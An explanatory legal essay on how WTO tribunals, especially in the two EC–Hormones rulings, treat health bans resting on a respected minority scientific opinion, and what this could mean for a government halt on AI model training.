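# Minority scientific opinion as a basis for precautionary bans: WTO case law and a halt on AI training

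## The trade rules and the terms used in these cases

The World Trade Organization (WTO) runs tribunals where one government can challenge another's trade restrictions. Some of these restrictions are health bans based on a minority view, meaning a scientific opinion that most of the relevant scientific community does not share. These cases raise the question of whether a government may ban something because a respected minority of scientists fears it. The answer might help a government that imposes a training halt, which is an order suspending the training of AI models above a stated threshold.

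In October 2008, the WTO's standing appeal tribunal, the Appellate Body, held in *United States – Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC – Hormones Dispute* that a health measure may rest on a minority scientific view if the view comes from a qualified and respected source. The conditions it attached are hard to understand without knowing the procedure and the treaty text behind them.

### How a dispute runs

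Only WTO members can bring a case, so a company or a group of scientists has to persuade a government to act for it. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* sets out the steps. The complaining government first requests consultations. If these don't settle the dispute within 60 days, it can request a Panel, the first-instance tribunal. The WTO sets up a separate Panel for each dispute, usually with three members.

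The responding member can delay a Panel only briefly. The members, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, must set up the Panel at the latest at the second meeting that has the request on its agenda, unless everyone present agrees not to. The complainant would have to agree too, so in practice the Panel is automatic. On 24 November 2026, for example, the United States objected to Brazil's first request for a Panel on additional US duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). A second request would succeed despite the same objection.

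Panelists are mostly trade specialists. The Understanding lists qualifications such as having argued a trade case, taught trade law or served as a senior trade official, but not scientific training. In disputes with scientific issues, a Panel should therefore take advice from experts, and it chooses them in consultation with the two governments. Those experts can matter a great deal when a ban rests on a minority view, because an expert from the majority will tend to find the minority's work unconvincing.

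The Panel's report becomes binding only when the Dispute Settlement Body adopts it. Adoption is nearly automatic, because it follows within 60 days unless a party appeals or every member present agrees to reject the report. An appeal can raise only questions of law. Three of the Appellate Body's seven members hear it, and they can uphold, modify or reverse the Panel's legal findings.

A government that loses must bring its measure into line with the treaty. If it cannot do so at once, it gets a reasonable period, with a guideline maximum of 15 months. If it still keeps the measure after that, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate. The formal term is "suspension of concessions or other obligations", which usually means raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The "suspension of obligations" in the name of the 2008 ruling was American retaliation over a European ban on hormone-treated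 beef. Retaliation may not exceed the trade harm the measure causes, and it must end when the measure is removed. The WTO cannot strike down a national law, so a government that believes its ban saves lives can keep the ban and accept the tariffs.

### What becomes of a Panel report today

Appointments to the Appellate Body require ordinary consensus, so any WTO member present can block them. The United States has done so for years. The Appellate Body has not functioned since December 2019, when, as the European Parliament's *The European Union and the World Trade Organization* explains, its members' terms had run out with no one to replace them. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reported the hundredth refusal in September 2026. On 24 November, Colombia presented the proposal to fill the vacancies for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 members. According to the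 WTO's account of that meeting, the United States replied that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and recalled 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

WTO members can still appeal Panel reports, but the Appellate Body currently cannot complete any appeal. Once a party appeals, the Dispute Settlement Body may not consider the Panel's report until the appeal is over. A government that loses before a Panel can therefore prevent the report from being adopted by appealing "into the void". The report's reasoning can still be cited, but the losing government has no duty to comply and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) describes how the United States did this in February, appealing a Panel ruling on its Inflation Reduction Act tax credits while blocking appointments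 to the Appellate Body for the 95th time.

Reports that neither side appeals still go to the Dispute Settlement Body for adoption. The parties can also jointly seek a delay. China and Türkiye had the Body postpone action until 17 December on a report about electric vehicles that members received in July 2026. Members have begun to discuss making Panel reports final, but so far only in information sessions.

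Some governments have built a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which the European Commission's *Interim appeal arrangement for WTO disputes becomes effective* (2020) announced. Participants send their appeals against each other to arbitrators, under a clause of the Understanding that lets any two members agree to arbitration. Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought the arrangement to 62 members with 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The arbitrators for each case are drawn at random from a pool of ten. Participants include the European Union, the United Kingdom, China, Japan, Canada, Australia, Brazil and Mexico. The newspaper's list does not include the United States.

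An award under the arrangement is binding, and the ordinary rules on compliance and retaliation apply to it. *EU wins in WTO appeal about Colombian anti-dumping duties on frozen fries* describes the first completed appeal, which Colombia essentially lost. Whether a ruling on a health ban has any force therefore depends on which members are in the dispute. A dispute between Canada and the European Union would end in a final ruling, but if either side is outside the arrangement, the loser can usually prevent one.

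### What the SPS Agreement asks of a government

Most of the cases concern one treaty, the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, or SPS Agreement. According to the WTO Secretariat, the treaty addresses how a country can make sure that its food is safe by its own standards, and how others can make sure that strict safety rules are not an excuse for protecting domestic producers. It does this by requiring governments to show the scientific basis for their rules.

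The WTO's Sanitary and Phytosanitary (SPS) Agreement covers only dangers from pests, from diseases, and from additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms in food, drink or animal feed. Training an AI model is none of these, so a training halt would have to be judged under other trade rules, the ones at issue in the French asbestos case.

Article 2.2 sets out the basic duty. A government may apply a health measure only as far as necessary to protect life or health, must base it on scientific principles, and may not maintain it "without sufficient scientific evidence". Article 5.1 also requires the government to base the measure on a risk assessment, "as appropriate to the circumstances". A risk assessment is the government's documented evaluation of whether and how a harm could arise. It must take account of the available scientific evidence and, where relevant, factors such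 as production methods, inspection and testing.

Annex A(4) defines a risk assessment, and the definition has two limbs.

- **Pests and diseases.** The government evaluates the *likelihood* that a pest or disease will enter, establish itself or spread, together with the biological and economic consequences. It has to do this "according to the sanitary or phytosanitary measures which might be applied", that is, with the possible precautions in view.
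- **Food, drink and feed.** The government evaluates the *potential* for adverse effects on human or animal health from additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms.

The difference between "likelihood" and "potential" matters for minority science because a few researchers may be able to show that a residue in meat could cause cancer long before anyone can estimate how often it does. On the wording alone, such a finding would do more to satisfy the food limb, which governs hormones in beef, than the pest limb, which governs diseases of imported apples.

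Neither article mentions majorities. The drafters referred to "sufficient" and "available" scientific evidence but did not specify how many scientists have to accept it. Much of the later case law is an attempt to fill that gap.

Article 5.7 lets a government adopt a provisional (temporary) measure when the evidence is insufficient for a proper assessment. The government must base the measure on the "available pertinent information", which can include what international organisations know and what other countries have done. It must also look for the missing evidence and review the measure within a reasonable period. Tribunals have drawn four conditions from this text, which can be hard to meet, as the provisional hormone bans show.

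### The right to choose how safe to be

Under the SPS Agreement, a government's scientific claims about a risk can be challenged, but the government decides how much risk to tolerate. The treaty calls this tolerance the "appropriate level of protection" and notes that it is also known as the "acceptable level of risk". Norway, a third party in the first hormones case, said that one country may want close to zero deaths from a substance while another accepts one death per million people a year, and that each is entitled to its choice. A government may also choose a higher level of protection than international standards provide, which the WTO's Appellate Body called an "autonomous right" when it ruled on that case in 1998.

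The right has limits. A government may not set very different levels of protection in different situations if the differences are arbitrary and result in discrimination or a disguised trade barrier. It also may not choose a measure that restricts trade more than its goal requires. To win on this second point, a complainant must identify an alternative that is reasonably available, achieves the same level of protection and restricts trade significantly less. The higher the chosen level, the harder it is to find such an alternative, and if a government really will accept almost no risk, a ban may be the only measure that achieves its chosen level.

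A government can refuse to accept even a tiny risk from a hormone, but it still needs a scientific assessment showing that the risk exists.

### How closely a tribunal looks

The standard of review determines how closely a tribunal examines a government's findings and how far it defers to them. For example, if a government's scientists conclude that a residue may cause cancer and the exporting country's scientists conclude that it does not, the standard determines how far the three trade specialists hearing the case should examine the scientific disagreement.

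Under de novo review, which is one extreme, the Panel decides the scientific question afresh, as if it were the regulator. A ban based on a minority view would probably fare badly, because a Panel without scientific training has good reason to side with most of the experts. Under total deference, the other extreme, the Panel would check only that the government had followed the required procedure and would accept its science as given. Almost any ban with supporting papers would then survive.

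In the 1998 appeal, the European Communities, as the EU was then known at the WTO, argued for a largely deferential standard from the Anti-Dumping Agreement, the WTO treaty on duties against underpriced imports. Under that standard, a Panel must not overturn a government's evaluation of the facts if the evaluation was unbiased and objective, even if the Panel would have reached a different conclusion. The Appellate Body refused because WTO members had written the standard into that treaty but not into the SPS Agreement, and applying it there might upset the balance between the powers they had given the WTO and those they had kept.

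The Appellate Body took the standard of review from Article 11 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, which requires a Panel to make "an objective assessment of the matter before it", including the facts. It held that this means neither de novo review, in which the Panel redoes the regulator's work, nor total deference to the regulator. Panels were "poorly suited" to de novo review, it said, and a Panel that simply accepted the national findings would not be making an objective assessment.

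This gives little guidance. It rules out the two extremes but leaves a wide range between them, perhaps because nobody wrote the phrase with contested science in mind. *DSU Article 11 and Appellate Review* (2020) traces the phrase to the rules of the Tokyo Round, an earlier set of trade negotiations, whose wording the drafters largely carried over. As a side effect, the article notes, a government can bring a dispute about evidence to the appeal tribunal by arguing that the Panel failed to assess the facts objectively, even though appeals are supposed to concern only law.

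The European side took the 2008 ruling to mean that panels need not decide what the best science is, according to a WTO (2008) news item on the ruling's adoption. The European side was an interested party, and the ruling's own test is more exact.

### Who has to prove what

The complaining government must first make a prima facie case, which means one strong enough that the Panel would have to rule for it if the other side gave no effective answer. The burden then passes to the government defending its ban.

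The Panel in the first hormones case reasoned that the SPS Agreement puts the burden of proof on whoever imposes a health measure, at least where the measure departs from an international standard. The Appellate Body reversed this, finding it "bereft of basis" in the treaty. A government that departs from an international standard is using a right, and an automatic burden of proof would often amount to a penalty for using it.

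This gives a defending government only limited help, because the complainant does not have to prove that the product is safe. It can instead show that no risk assessment exists or that the existing one does not support the ban, and a government with weak documentation will struggle to answer.

### Precaution

A government in that position may invoke the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that one need not wait for full proof before acting against a serious danger. In the first hormones case, the European Communities argued that the principle had become a general rule of customary international law, which binds states whether or not a treaty contains it, and that it should guide the reading of Article 5.1. The United States answered that precaution was more an "approach" than a principle. Canada considered it an emerging principle that might one day become law.

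The Appellate Body declined to settle that argument, calling it "important, but abstract". It found that the SPS Agreement reflects precaution in Article 5.7, in the preamble, and in members' right to choose a higher level of protection than international standards provide. But the members had not made precaution an excuse for breaking the agreement's other rules, so it could not override the duty to base a measure on a risk assessment.

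The Appellate Body still gave precaution some role. It said that a panel deciding whether the evidence for a measure is "sufficient" should bear in mind that responsible governments commonly act with prudence where a risk is irreversible, for instance where people may die. Evidence too weak to justify banning something that causes a rash might therefore be enough to justify banning something lethal. The Appellate Body did not explain how much difference this should make.

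## The first hormones ruling (1998): where the rule on minority opinion came from

The WTO Appellate Body gave precaution this limited role in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998). The case concerned a European Communities ban on the sale of meat from cattle that had been given any of six hormones to make them grow faster. Oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone occur naturally in people and animals, while zeranol, melengestrol acetate (MGA) and trenbolone are synthetic compounds that imitate them. The ban covered both European and imported meat, with exceptions for veterinary treatment and breeding.

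### How Europe came to ban the hormones

The ban grew out of a consumer scare. The WTO Panel's report, *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1997), begins its account in the 1970s, when French veal producers were illegally using the synthetic oestrogen DES and Italians suspected veal of causing hormonal irregularities in adolescents. Consumer groups called for a boycott, and the veal market suffered badly. In 1981 the Council of Ministers, which represents the member states, prohibited hormones in farm animals, but it let national governments keep allowing five of the six for growth promotion until scientists had examined them.

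That examination did not support a ban. A scientific group under Professor G. E. Lamming concluded in 1982 that the three natural hormones would not harm consumers if farmers used them under appropriate conditions. It wanted more data on trenbolone and zeranol. In 1984 the European Commission proposed allowing controlled use of the natural hormones, but the European Parliament and the Council rejected this. The Council banned all the hormones for growth promotion at the end of 1985, and did so again in March 1988 after the European Court of Justice had annulled the first ban on procedural grounds. In 1989 a parliamentary inquiry argued that only a ban would restore confidence in meat, and doubted that farmers would keep to the scientists' conditions for safe use.

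The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives was no more worried than the Lamming group. This committee of independent scientists assesses veterinary drugs for the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards. It thought residues of the natural hormones were unlikely to be a hazard and saw no need for a limit. For zeranol, it started from studies on monkeys and applied a hundredfold safety factor. On that basis, someone who ate half a kilogram of meat every day for life could safely eat meat with 70 micrograms of zeranol per kilogram. Properly treated cattle averaged no more than 0.2 micrograms per kilogram in muscle and 10 in liver. Codex adopted standards for five of the hormones by majority vote in 1995, after a 1991 vote to adopt standards for four of them failed.

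### The complaint and the choice of experts

The United States had answered the 1988 legislation with trade sanctions, which it kept until July 1996. Under the rules that preceded the WTO, either side could veto a panel, and Christoforou (2000) recalls in *Settlement of Science-Based Trade Disputes in the WTO* that each vetoed the panel the other proposed. The WTO's rules removed the veto. The United States and then Canada obtained panels in 1996, and the same three members served on both.

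Europe asked the Panel to take scientific advice from a formal expert review group. The United States thought experts unnecessary but agreed that the rules for such a group should apply if the Panel consulted any. The Panel instead chose five scientists to advise it as individuals. It took two from names that Codex had proposed, one from a list by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), and one from each side's list. Christoforou, a legal adviser at the European Commission writing in a personal capacity, complains that three of the five regularly sat on Codex scientific committees, and that one had been rapporteur for the committee's assessment of the same hormones. He worked for the losing side, but his complaint is fair, because a scientist who helped to write the majority's assessment is not a neutral judge of the minority's.

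The choice of individuals may also have helped Europe, since one expert could disagree with the others in public, and one did.

### Paragraph 194

In August 1997 the Panel ruled against the ban. It had compared the scientific conclusion implicit in the ban, that the hormones are unsafe, with the conclusions of the studies Europe relied on, and found that they did not match. The Appellate Body considered this comparison useful but not decisive. It read Article 5.1 as requiring that the results of the risk assessment "sufficiently warrant", or reasonably support, the measure. This standard is looser than a match and leaves room for minority opinion.

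Under paragraph 194 of the ruling, a risk assessment can set out both the mainstream view and the opinions of scientists who disagree. It does not have to reach a single conclusion that coincides with the view behind the measure. The Appellate Body said that disagreement among qualified scientists who have investigated the particular issue may itself indicate that the science is uncertain. It observed that responsible governments mostly follow mainstream opinion, but that other governments, "equally responsible and representative", may act in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources".

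The Appellate Body said only that relying on a divergent opinion does not by itself show that the measure lacks a reasonable relationship to the risk assessment, so a government that relies on one can still lose. It thought this especially true where the risk is life-threatening and people perceive it as a clear and imminent threat to public health. The word "especially" suggests that these features strengthen a government's position but are not required. Still, the passage helps a government worried about a slow or distant harm less than one facing an epidemic. A tribunal must decide case by case whether a reasonable relationship exists, weighing everything that rationally bears on the possible harm. The Appellate Body made a similar statement about minority opinion in the French asbestos case.

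Another part of the ruling makes such a ban easier to defend. The Panel had wanted proof that European institutions took the scientific studies into account when they adopted or maintained the ban. The Appellate Body found no such requirement in the treaty. A government may rely on an assessment by another country or by an international organisation, and the assessment and the measure must be objectively related, regardless of what officials had read. The legal scholar Gruszczynski, in *Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement*, infers that a government may even present evidence produced while the Panel is sitting. A ban that began as a response to public fear can therefore survive if adequate science emerges later.

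### Why the European studies were not enough

Europe had no such science in 1998. Some of the reports it submitted to defend its ban did qualify as risk assessments, notably those of the Lamming group and the FAO/WHO committee, but they had found the hormones safe for growth promotion if farmers followed good veterinary practice.

The rest of Europe's evidence did point to cancer. Europe relied most on IARC's 1987 monographs and on articles and opinions by individual scientists, seven of whom attended the Panel's expert meeting in the European delegation. The Appellate Body accepted that this material showed a general risk of cancer from the hormones. But the treaty requires an evaluation of the harm that could arise from contaminants or additives *in food*. None of these scientists had evaluated residues in meat from cattle treated for growth promotion, so their work was relevant but not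 "sufficiently specific". The Panel's experts also said that the FAO/WHO committee had already considered the IARC data when it found the residues safe.

This specificity requirement was even harder to meet for MGA. Europe argued by analogy that MGA imitates progesterone, and that the IARC monographs covered progesterone's class of hormones. But Europe had no study of how closely MGA resembles the other hormones, or of what its residues do to people who eat them. The United States and Canada had assessed MGA but declined to share the material, calling it proprietary and confidential. The Appellate Body still upheld the finding that no risk assessment for MGA existed. A complainant can thus withhold its own safety data and win, which seems hard on the defending government.

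Europe had a better argument, based on the parliamentary inquiry's earlier doubt that farmers would use hormones properly. If hormones are safe only when used properly, then misuse and the difficulty of detecting it are also risks. The Panel had refused to consider these risks because it did not think they were scientific. The Appellate Body called that exclusion a fundamental legal error. It said a risk assessment concerns harm in "the real world where people live and work and die", not only in a laboratory.

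But nobody had assessed the risk of misuse either. Europe did not submit the original studies and evidence that the parliamentary inquiry had heard. It could point to only one paper from its 1995 scientific conference that treated misuse and control systematically. That paper set out a theoretical framework but did not investigate what happened on farms or at borders. The Appellate Body thought the paper might at best be the beginning of an assessment.

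### Dr Lucier's estimate

Dr Lucier, one of the Panel's own experts, came closest to a specific finding. According to the WTO's transcript of the February 1997 hearing, he argued that the usual concept of a safe daily dose does not work for oestrogens. That concept depends on a threshold below which a substance has no effect, and he said a woman's own oestrogen already puts her above any threshold for cancer. If her body contains 100,000 molecules of oestradiol and a meal adds one more, he argued, her body cannot distinguish the new molecule from the others, and her risk rises very slightly.

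He then estimated that of every million women alive in the United States, Canada and Europe, about 110,000 would get breast cancer. Several thousand of those cases might be related to all the oestrogens that women take in from outside sources, including eggs, meat, plants and fungi. One case would come from eating meat that contained oestrogens used as a growth promoter, assuming that farmers used them as prescribed. Another expert, Dr McLean, pointed out that one was a maximum and that the true figure could be as low as essentially zero, and Dr Lucier agreed.

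The European Union had 371 million inhabitants in 1995, and the Appellate Body calculated in a footnote that up to 371 of them could get cancer if the estimate was realistic. That number is too high, because Dr Lucier's figure was per million women and the population includes men. The correct maximum is roughly half as large. That would still mean well over a hundred people getting cancer during their lifetimes, and a government might reasonably want to protect them.

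In paragraph 198, the Appellate Body explained why the estimate was not enough to support the ban. Dr Lucier did not present it as the result of studies he had carried out or supervised on hormone residues in meat from treated cattle. The scientists behind the assessments Europe submitted had considered those residues specifically and reached the opposite conclusion. The Appellate Body held that his "single divergent opinion" was not reasonably sufficient to overturn theirs. Paragraph 194 had referred to qualified scientists "who have investigated the particular issue at hand", and Dr Lucier had not investigated the residues. The Appellate Body did not question his qualifications or call the risk too small.

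This rule is sensible for most evidence but works badly for very small risks. Gruszczynski, following the legal scholar Alan Sykes, asks how anyone could produce a specific assessment of an effect that strikes one person in a million. On Dr Lucier's numbers, a researcher would have to find one extra cancer among 110,000 cases. Two groups of a million women would typically differ by several hundred cases through chance alone, so no study of meat-eaters could detect the effect. Scientists can only extrapolate from more general work on oestrogen, and if a tribunal rejects the extrapolation, the government's right to refuse even tiny risks is, as Gruszczynski puts it, illusory. The Appellate Body could reply that it objected to the lack of residue studies supporting Dr Lucier's opinion, and that scientists can study residues and their effects on cells or animals without counting cancers in people.

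### How much risk a government must show

The Panel had dismissed Dr Lucier's figure as a statistical range and "not a scientifically identified risk". The Appellate Body found that the Panel used this phrase and the similar "identifiable risk" to mean two different things.

The Panel was partly right. Science can never prove that a substance will never harm anyone. This theoretical uncertainty applies to everything people eat, so if it counted as a risk, a government could ban any food. The Appellate Body agreed with the Panel that such uncertainty is not the kind of risk that Article 5.1 requires a government to assess. The risk must be ascertainable, because otherwise a government could not know or show that it exists.

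The Panel also seemed to require a minimum size of risk, but the Appellate Body found no basis for that in the treaty. The Panel had been wrong to treat "probability" as a synonym for "potential" in the part of the definition that covers food. A government therefore does not have to show that a risk reaches any minimum size. If good evidence shows that a residue can cause cancer in one person in a million, that is an ascertainable risk.

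Gruszczynski objects to the line between ascertainable and theoretical risks because some risks that are theoretical today will turn out to be real, and governments cannot protect people from them in the meantime. He thinks provisional measures only partly solve this problem.

Europe tried to fill the gaps in its evidence with the precautionary principle. It took the principle to mean that a government may act before all scientists around the world agree on the possibility and size of a risk. The Appellate Body said something similar about minority opinion, but it reached its rule by interpreting the words "based on" in Article 5.1. It did not let the precautionary principle make up for a missing risk assessment. Europe had also expressly declined to rely on Article 5.7, the provision on provisional measures.

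The ban therefore violated Article 5.1, but Europe kept it. From the summer of 1999, the United States and Canada charged duties of 100% on European exports worth US$116.8 million and CAN$11.3 million respectively, according to EU DG External Trade (2008). Meanwhile, Europe gathered the new studies on which it based its 2003 directive.

### The Commission's version of the rule

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) set out when the Commission would act on incomplete science. Under the heading "The triggering factor", it said that decision-makers should take due account of a view held by only a minority of scientists, "provided the credibility and reputation of this fraction are recognised". A footnote quoted the Appellate Body's sentence about divergent views and scientific uncertainty, but cited paragraph 124, on precaution, instead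 of paragraph 194, where the sentence appears.

The wrong number is a small slip, but the Commission also applied the rule to a different kind of case. The Appellate Body was discussing what a risk assessment may contain when a government defends an ordinary, permanent measure. The Commission made minority opinion a possible reason to invoke the precautionary principle, which it reserved for cases where the data are insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise. It also described precaution as a "full-fledged and general principle of international law" and said that the WTO agreements confirmed this, although the Appellate Body had declined to go nearly that far.

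The European Commission did not treat support from a reputable minority of scientists as sufficient for a ban. It first wanted as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. Any measure should then be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with earlier measures, and officials should weigh its costs and benefits and review it as the science develops. The Commission thought a total ban might be disproportionate in some cases and the only possible response in others. These guidelines were for Europe's own decisions and could not change what a WTO tribunal would require.

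### What makes a source "qualified and respected"

Neither body explained how good a minority opinion has to be. The Commission did not say who must recognise the minority's reputation, and the Appellate Body did not define "qualified and respected sources". Dr Lucier's case gives little guidance because, as Gruszczynski reads it, the Appellate Body rejected his opinion for lack of specificity rather than scientific quality.

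Scholars disagreed about what standard should apply to minority opinion. Sykes warned that if any dissenting opinion is enough, the duty to assess risks becomes a minor formality, because a government can always find an expert who dissents. Dale McNiel thought a government should have evidence that prominent scientists would accept as scientific. Jacqueline Peel feared instead that the demand for specific evidence would exclude most minority views in practice, because such views usually start from findings that are suggestive but not yet definite. David Hurst expected tribunals to examine the link between a ban and the risk assessment more closely when the ban rests on minority science. Gruszczynski thought they would examine the minority opinion itself more closely, because a tribunal can presume that a mainstream view is plausible but may have to examine the evidence behind a divergent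 one. In 2006 he concluded that some threshold of scientific reliability was necessary and that the Appellate Body would have to define it.

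## The second hormones ruling (2008): the test for a ban resting on minority science

The Appellate Body partly defined that threshold in 2008, when the European hormone ban came before it again. By then Europe had the residue studies it had lacked ten years earlier. Four of the six experts who advised the new Panel still found Europe's evidence on cancer missing or insufficient, and the Appellate Body had to decide whether that was enough for Europe to lose.

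### Seventeen studies and a new ban

Europe had 15 months to comply with the 1998 ruling. On 12 May 1999, the day before the period ended, it told the WTO that, given the first results of a new risk assessment, it could not lift the ban. According to the WTO report on the second case, the European Commission had commissioned 17 studies of the six hormones. The Commission's Scientific Committee on Veterinary Measures relating to Public Health published an opinion on the risks on 30 April 1999.

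That opinion came out before all 17 studies had finished. The committee then looked at newer reports from a British committee, from the EU's medicines agency, and from the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), the international body that had judged the hormones safe. In May 2000 it said these reports gave it no convincing reason to revise its conclusions. In April 2002, with the final results of all 17 studies, it again saw no need for changes. Europe now had far more work on residues in meat than it had submitted in the first case, though a critic could say that the committee had made up its mind early.

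In September 2003 the EU adopted Directive 2003/74/EC. It kept the permanent ban on oestradiol-17β (oestradiol) and banned the other five hormones provisionally, which raised a separate legal question. The EU told the WTO that it had now complied and that the sanctions should end. The United States and Canada disagreed and kept their duties.

The exporting country normally challenges a health ban, but the United States and Canada already had permission to retaliate and so had little reason to bring a new complaint. Europe sued them instead, claiming that its directive had removed the offending measure and that their retaliation therefore had to end. To judge that claim, the Panel had to examine whether the directive complied with the SPS Agreement, so Europe spent much of the case defending its own ban even though it was the complainant.

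### The dispute over DNA damage

The United States thought the hormone residues in beef were trivial. Its appeal brief, the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Appellee Submission of the United States of America* (2008), gives 3 to 17 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of oestradiol per gram of muscle in treated steers, compared with 5 in untreated ones. Butter has 82 picograms per gram, and eggs have 120 to 200. A human body can produce about 2,000 times as much oestradiol in a day as a 250-gram serving of treated beef contains.

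The comparison with eggs does not help the American case much in law, because the Appellate Body had held in 1998 that hormones added to meat differ fundamentally from natural ones. Regulating the natural ones, it reasoned, would require a massive intervention in nature and people's ordinary lives. The comparison with the human body is less reassuring for children than for adults. Dr Guttenplan, one of the Panel's experts, thought that a child before puberty might take in oestradiol from treated meat at a rate within a factor of ten of what the child's body produces.

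The main disagreement was about how oestradiol causes cancer. If it does so only by acting as a hormone, there is probably a dose too small to matter, and regulators can set a safe daily intake. If it also damages DNA (is genotoxic), even a tiny dose might start a tumour, and regulators might be unable to call any dose safe.

The European committee concluded that oestradiol is genotoxic. In 1999 it cited growing evidence that oestrogens react with DNA and cause mutations, probably through the substances the body turns them into. It considered oestradiol a "complete carcinogen", one that both starts tumours and promotes their growth. It said the data did not allow a numerical estimate of the risk from meat, and that any extra exposure was a potential risk, especially for children before puberty. By 2002 it called the data on genotoxicity convincing.

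Europe's chosen level of protection was "no (avoidable) risk", which ruled out any unnecessary exposure to genotoxic chemicals deliberately added to food. If oestradiol is genotoxic at any dose, a ban follows almost automatically from that goal. The committee also raised concerns about growth, fertility and immunity, but its genotoxicity finding was central to its case for the ban.

The Panel's experts disagreed about that finding:

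- Dr Boobis saw no good evidence that oestradiol is genotoxic *in vivo*, that is, in a living body. He thought the cancers in the studies fitted a hormonal mechanism, with a threshold well above what people take in from treated meat.
- Dr Boisseau thought that nobody had yet demonstrated genotoxicity *in vivo*. With one exception, he said, the recent data confirmed earlier studies that had found no such effect in the bone marrow of living animals.
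- Dr Cogliano said that neither side had demonstrated its position. Europe assumed that there was no threshold, the United States and Canada assumed that there was one, and each interpreted the available evidence accordingly.
- Dr Guttenplan pointed to a study that reported mutations in the skin of living mice after exposure to a substance formed from oestradiol. He considered the evidence "much stronger" than it had been.

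Dr Guttenplan gave Europe the most support. He said that Europe had done "a thorough job" of identifying the potential for harm from oestradiol in treated meat, and that this potential seemed reasonable. But he called the evidence of actual harm weak, because the animal models were limited and basically no studies compared people who ate treated meat with people who ate untreated meat. At the Panel's hearing he agreed with Dr Boobis and Dr Boisseau that the residues posed no appreciable risk of cancer. All the experts who answered the question about cancer risk said that nobody could guarantee zero risk, but that the risk was too small to calculate.

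### How the Panel chose between the experts

The Panel sometimes followed the majority of its experts. When they were too divided, it accepted the view that seemed most specific to the question and best supported by arguments and evidence. On this basis, it found that the evidence in the European opinions did not support the claim that oestradiol's genotoxicity had been demonstrated or that residues in meat increase the risk of cancer. It also found that Europe had not specifically evaluated whether those residues could cause harm. It concluded that Europe had no valid risk assessment for oestradiol and that the permanent ban violated Article 5.1.

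The Appellate Body found that the Panel had applied the wrong standard of review. The government assesses the risk, and a Panel only reviews the assessment. According to paragraph 590 of the WTO report, the Panel must determine whether "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" support the assessment, not whether it is correct.

### The four steps

Paragraph 591 turns this into a procedure.

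1. The Panel identifies the scientific basis on which the government adopted the measure. This may be a minority view.
2. The Panel verifies that this basis comes from a qualified and respected source. The work must have the scientific and methodological rigour of reputable science, so that it counts as legitimate science by the standards of the relevant scientific community. The wider community does not have to accept the view as correct.
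3. The Panel assesses whether the government's reasoning is objective and coherent. It does so by checking whether the government's particular conclusions find sufficient support in the evidence the government relies on.
4. The Panel determines whether the results of the risk assessment "sufficiently warrant" the measure. Here too, the supporting science may be a minority view if it comes from a qualified and respected source.

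This is firmer than the guarded wording of 1998. The Appellate Body quoted its earlier remark about life-threatening and imminent risks, but none of the four steps requires the danger to be grave or imminent.

The phrase "legitimate science" partly answers Gruszczynski's call for a threshold of reliability. A government can rely on a dissenting scientist only if the dissenter's methods satisfy other scientists in the field, so a doctorate alone is not enough. The majority largely sets the standards for those methods, but a minority can still meet them, because scientists often recognise competent work whose conclusion they reject. Journals would publish few controversies if they didn't. The standard would be less fair to a minority that rejects the field's methods as well as its conclusions. The Appellate Body did not define a "qualified and respected" source, so it is unclear, for example,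 whether a distinguished scientist from a neighbouring discipline would count.

Paragraph 592 limits what a Panel may ask its experts. The experts may help the Panel identify the scientific basis of the measure and verify that this basis comes from a qualified and respected source. They may also advise on whether the reasoning is objective and coherent, whether the evidence sufficiently supports the conclusions, and how the assessment relates to the measure. The Panel may not ask them whether they would have assessed the risk in the same way and reached the same conclusions.

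This is difficult for the experts. Dr Boobis, for example, would have had to set aside his own belief about oestradiol and say whether the European studies could support the opposite belief. Academics do something similar when they pass a doctoral thesis they disagree with. The two judgements can still be hard to separate, because an expert who thinks a conclusion is wrong will often also think the evidence for it is insufficient.

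### What the Panel should have done about genotoxicity

The Appellate Body said the Panel should have started its analysis of the DNA damage dispute with the European opinions and identified the studies behind the committee's conclusion. The Panel should then have checked whether those studies came from a qualified and respected source and whether the committee had reasoned from them objectively and coherently. It should have examined in the same way the claim that nobody could set a safe threshold. The committee had cited several studies in 1999 and more in 2002, but the Panel mentioned none of them in its analysis. Most of that analysis summarised the experts' views, and it often read as a general discussion of whether scientists widely accept that oestradiol is genotoxic.

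The Panel also ruled against Europe without explaining why the testimony that helped Europe did not matter, though it summarised some of that testimony. Dr Cogliano's answers might have shown that some scientists accepted the European position, and Dr Guttenplan's mouse study concerned the point in dispute, damage in a living animal. The Appellate Body held that the Panel had in effect disregarded evidence and had therefore failed to assess the facts objectively.

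The Appellate Body did not uphold the Panel's finding, even though the experts agreed that there was no appreciable risk of cancer. It said that deciding whether there was such a risk was not the Panel's task, and even less that of its experts.

The treaty sets no minimum size of risk, and Europe had chosen to accept no avoidable risk. An expert who calls a risk negligible is therefore giving an opinion on something the government may decide for itself. This is perhaps the hardest part of the ruling to accept, because it is fair to wonder whom the ban protected if even the expert most favourable to Europe thought the risk too small to calculate. The experts' views would have mattered more if the experts had said that the cited studies could not show any risk at all.

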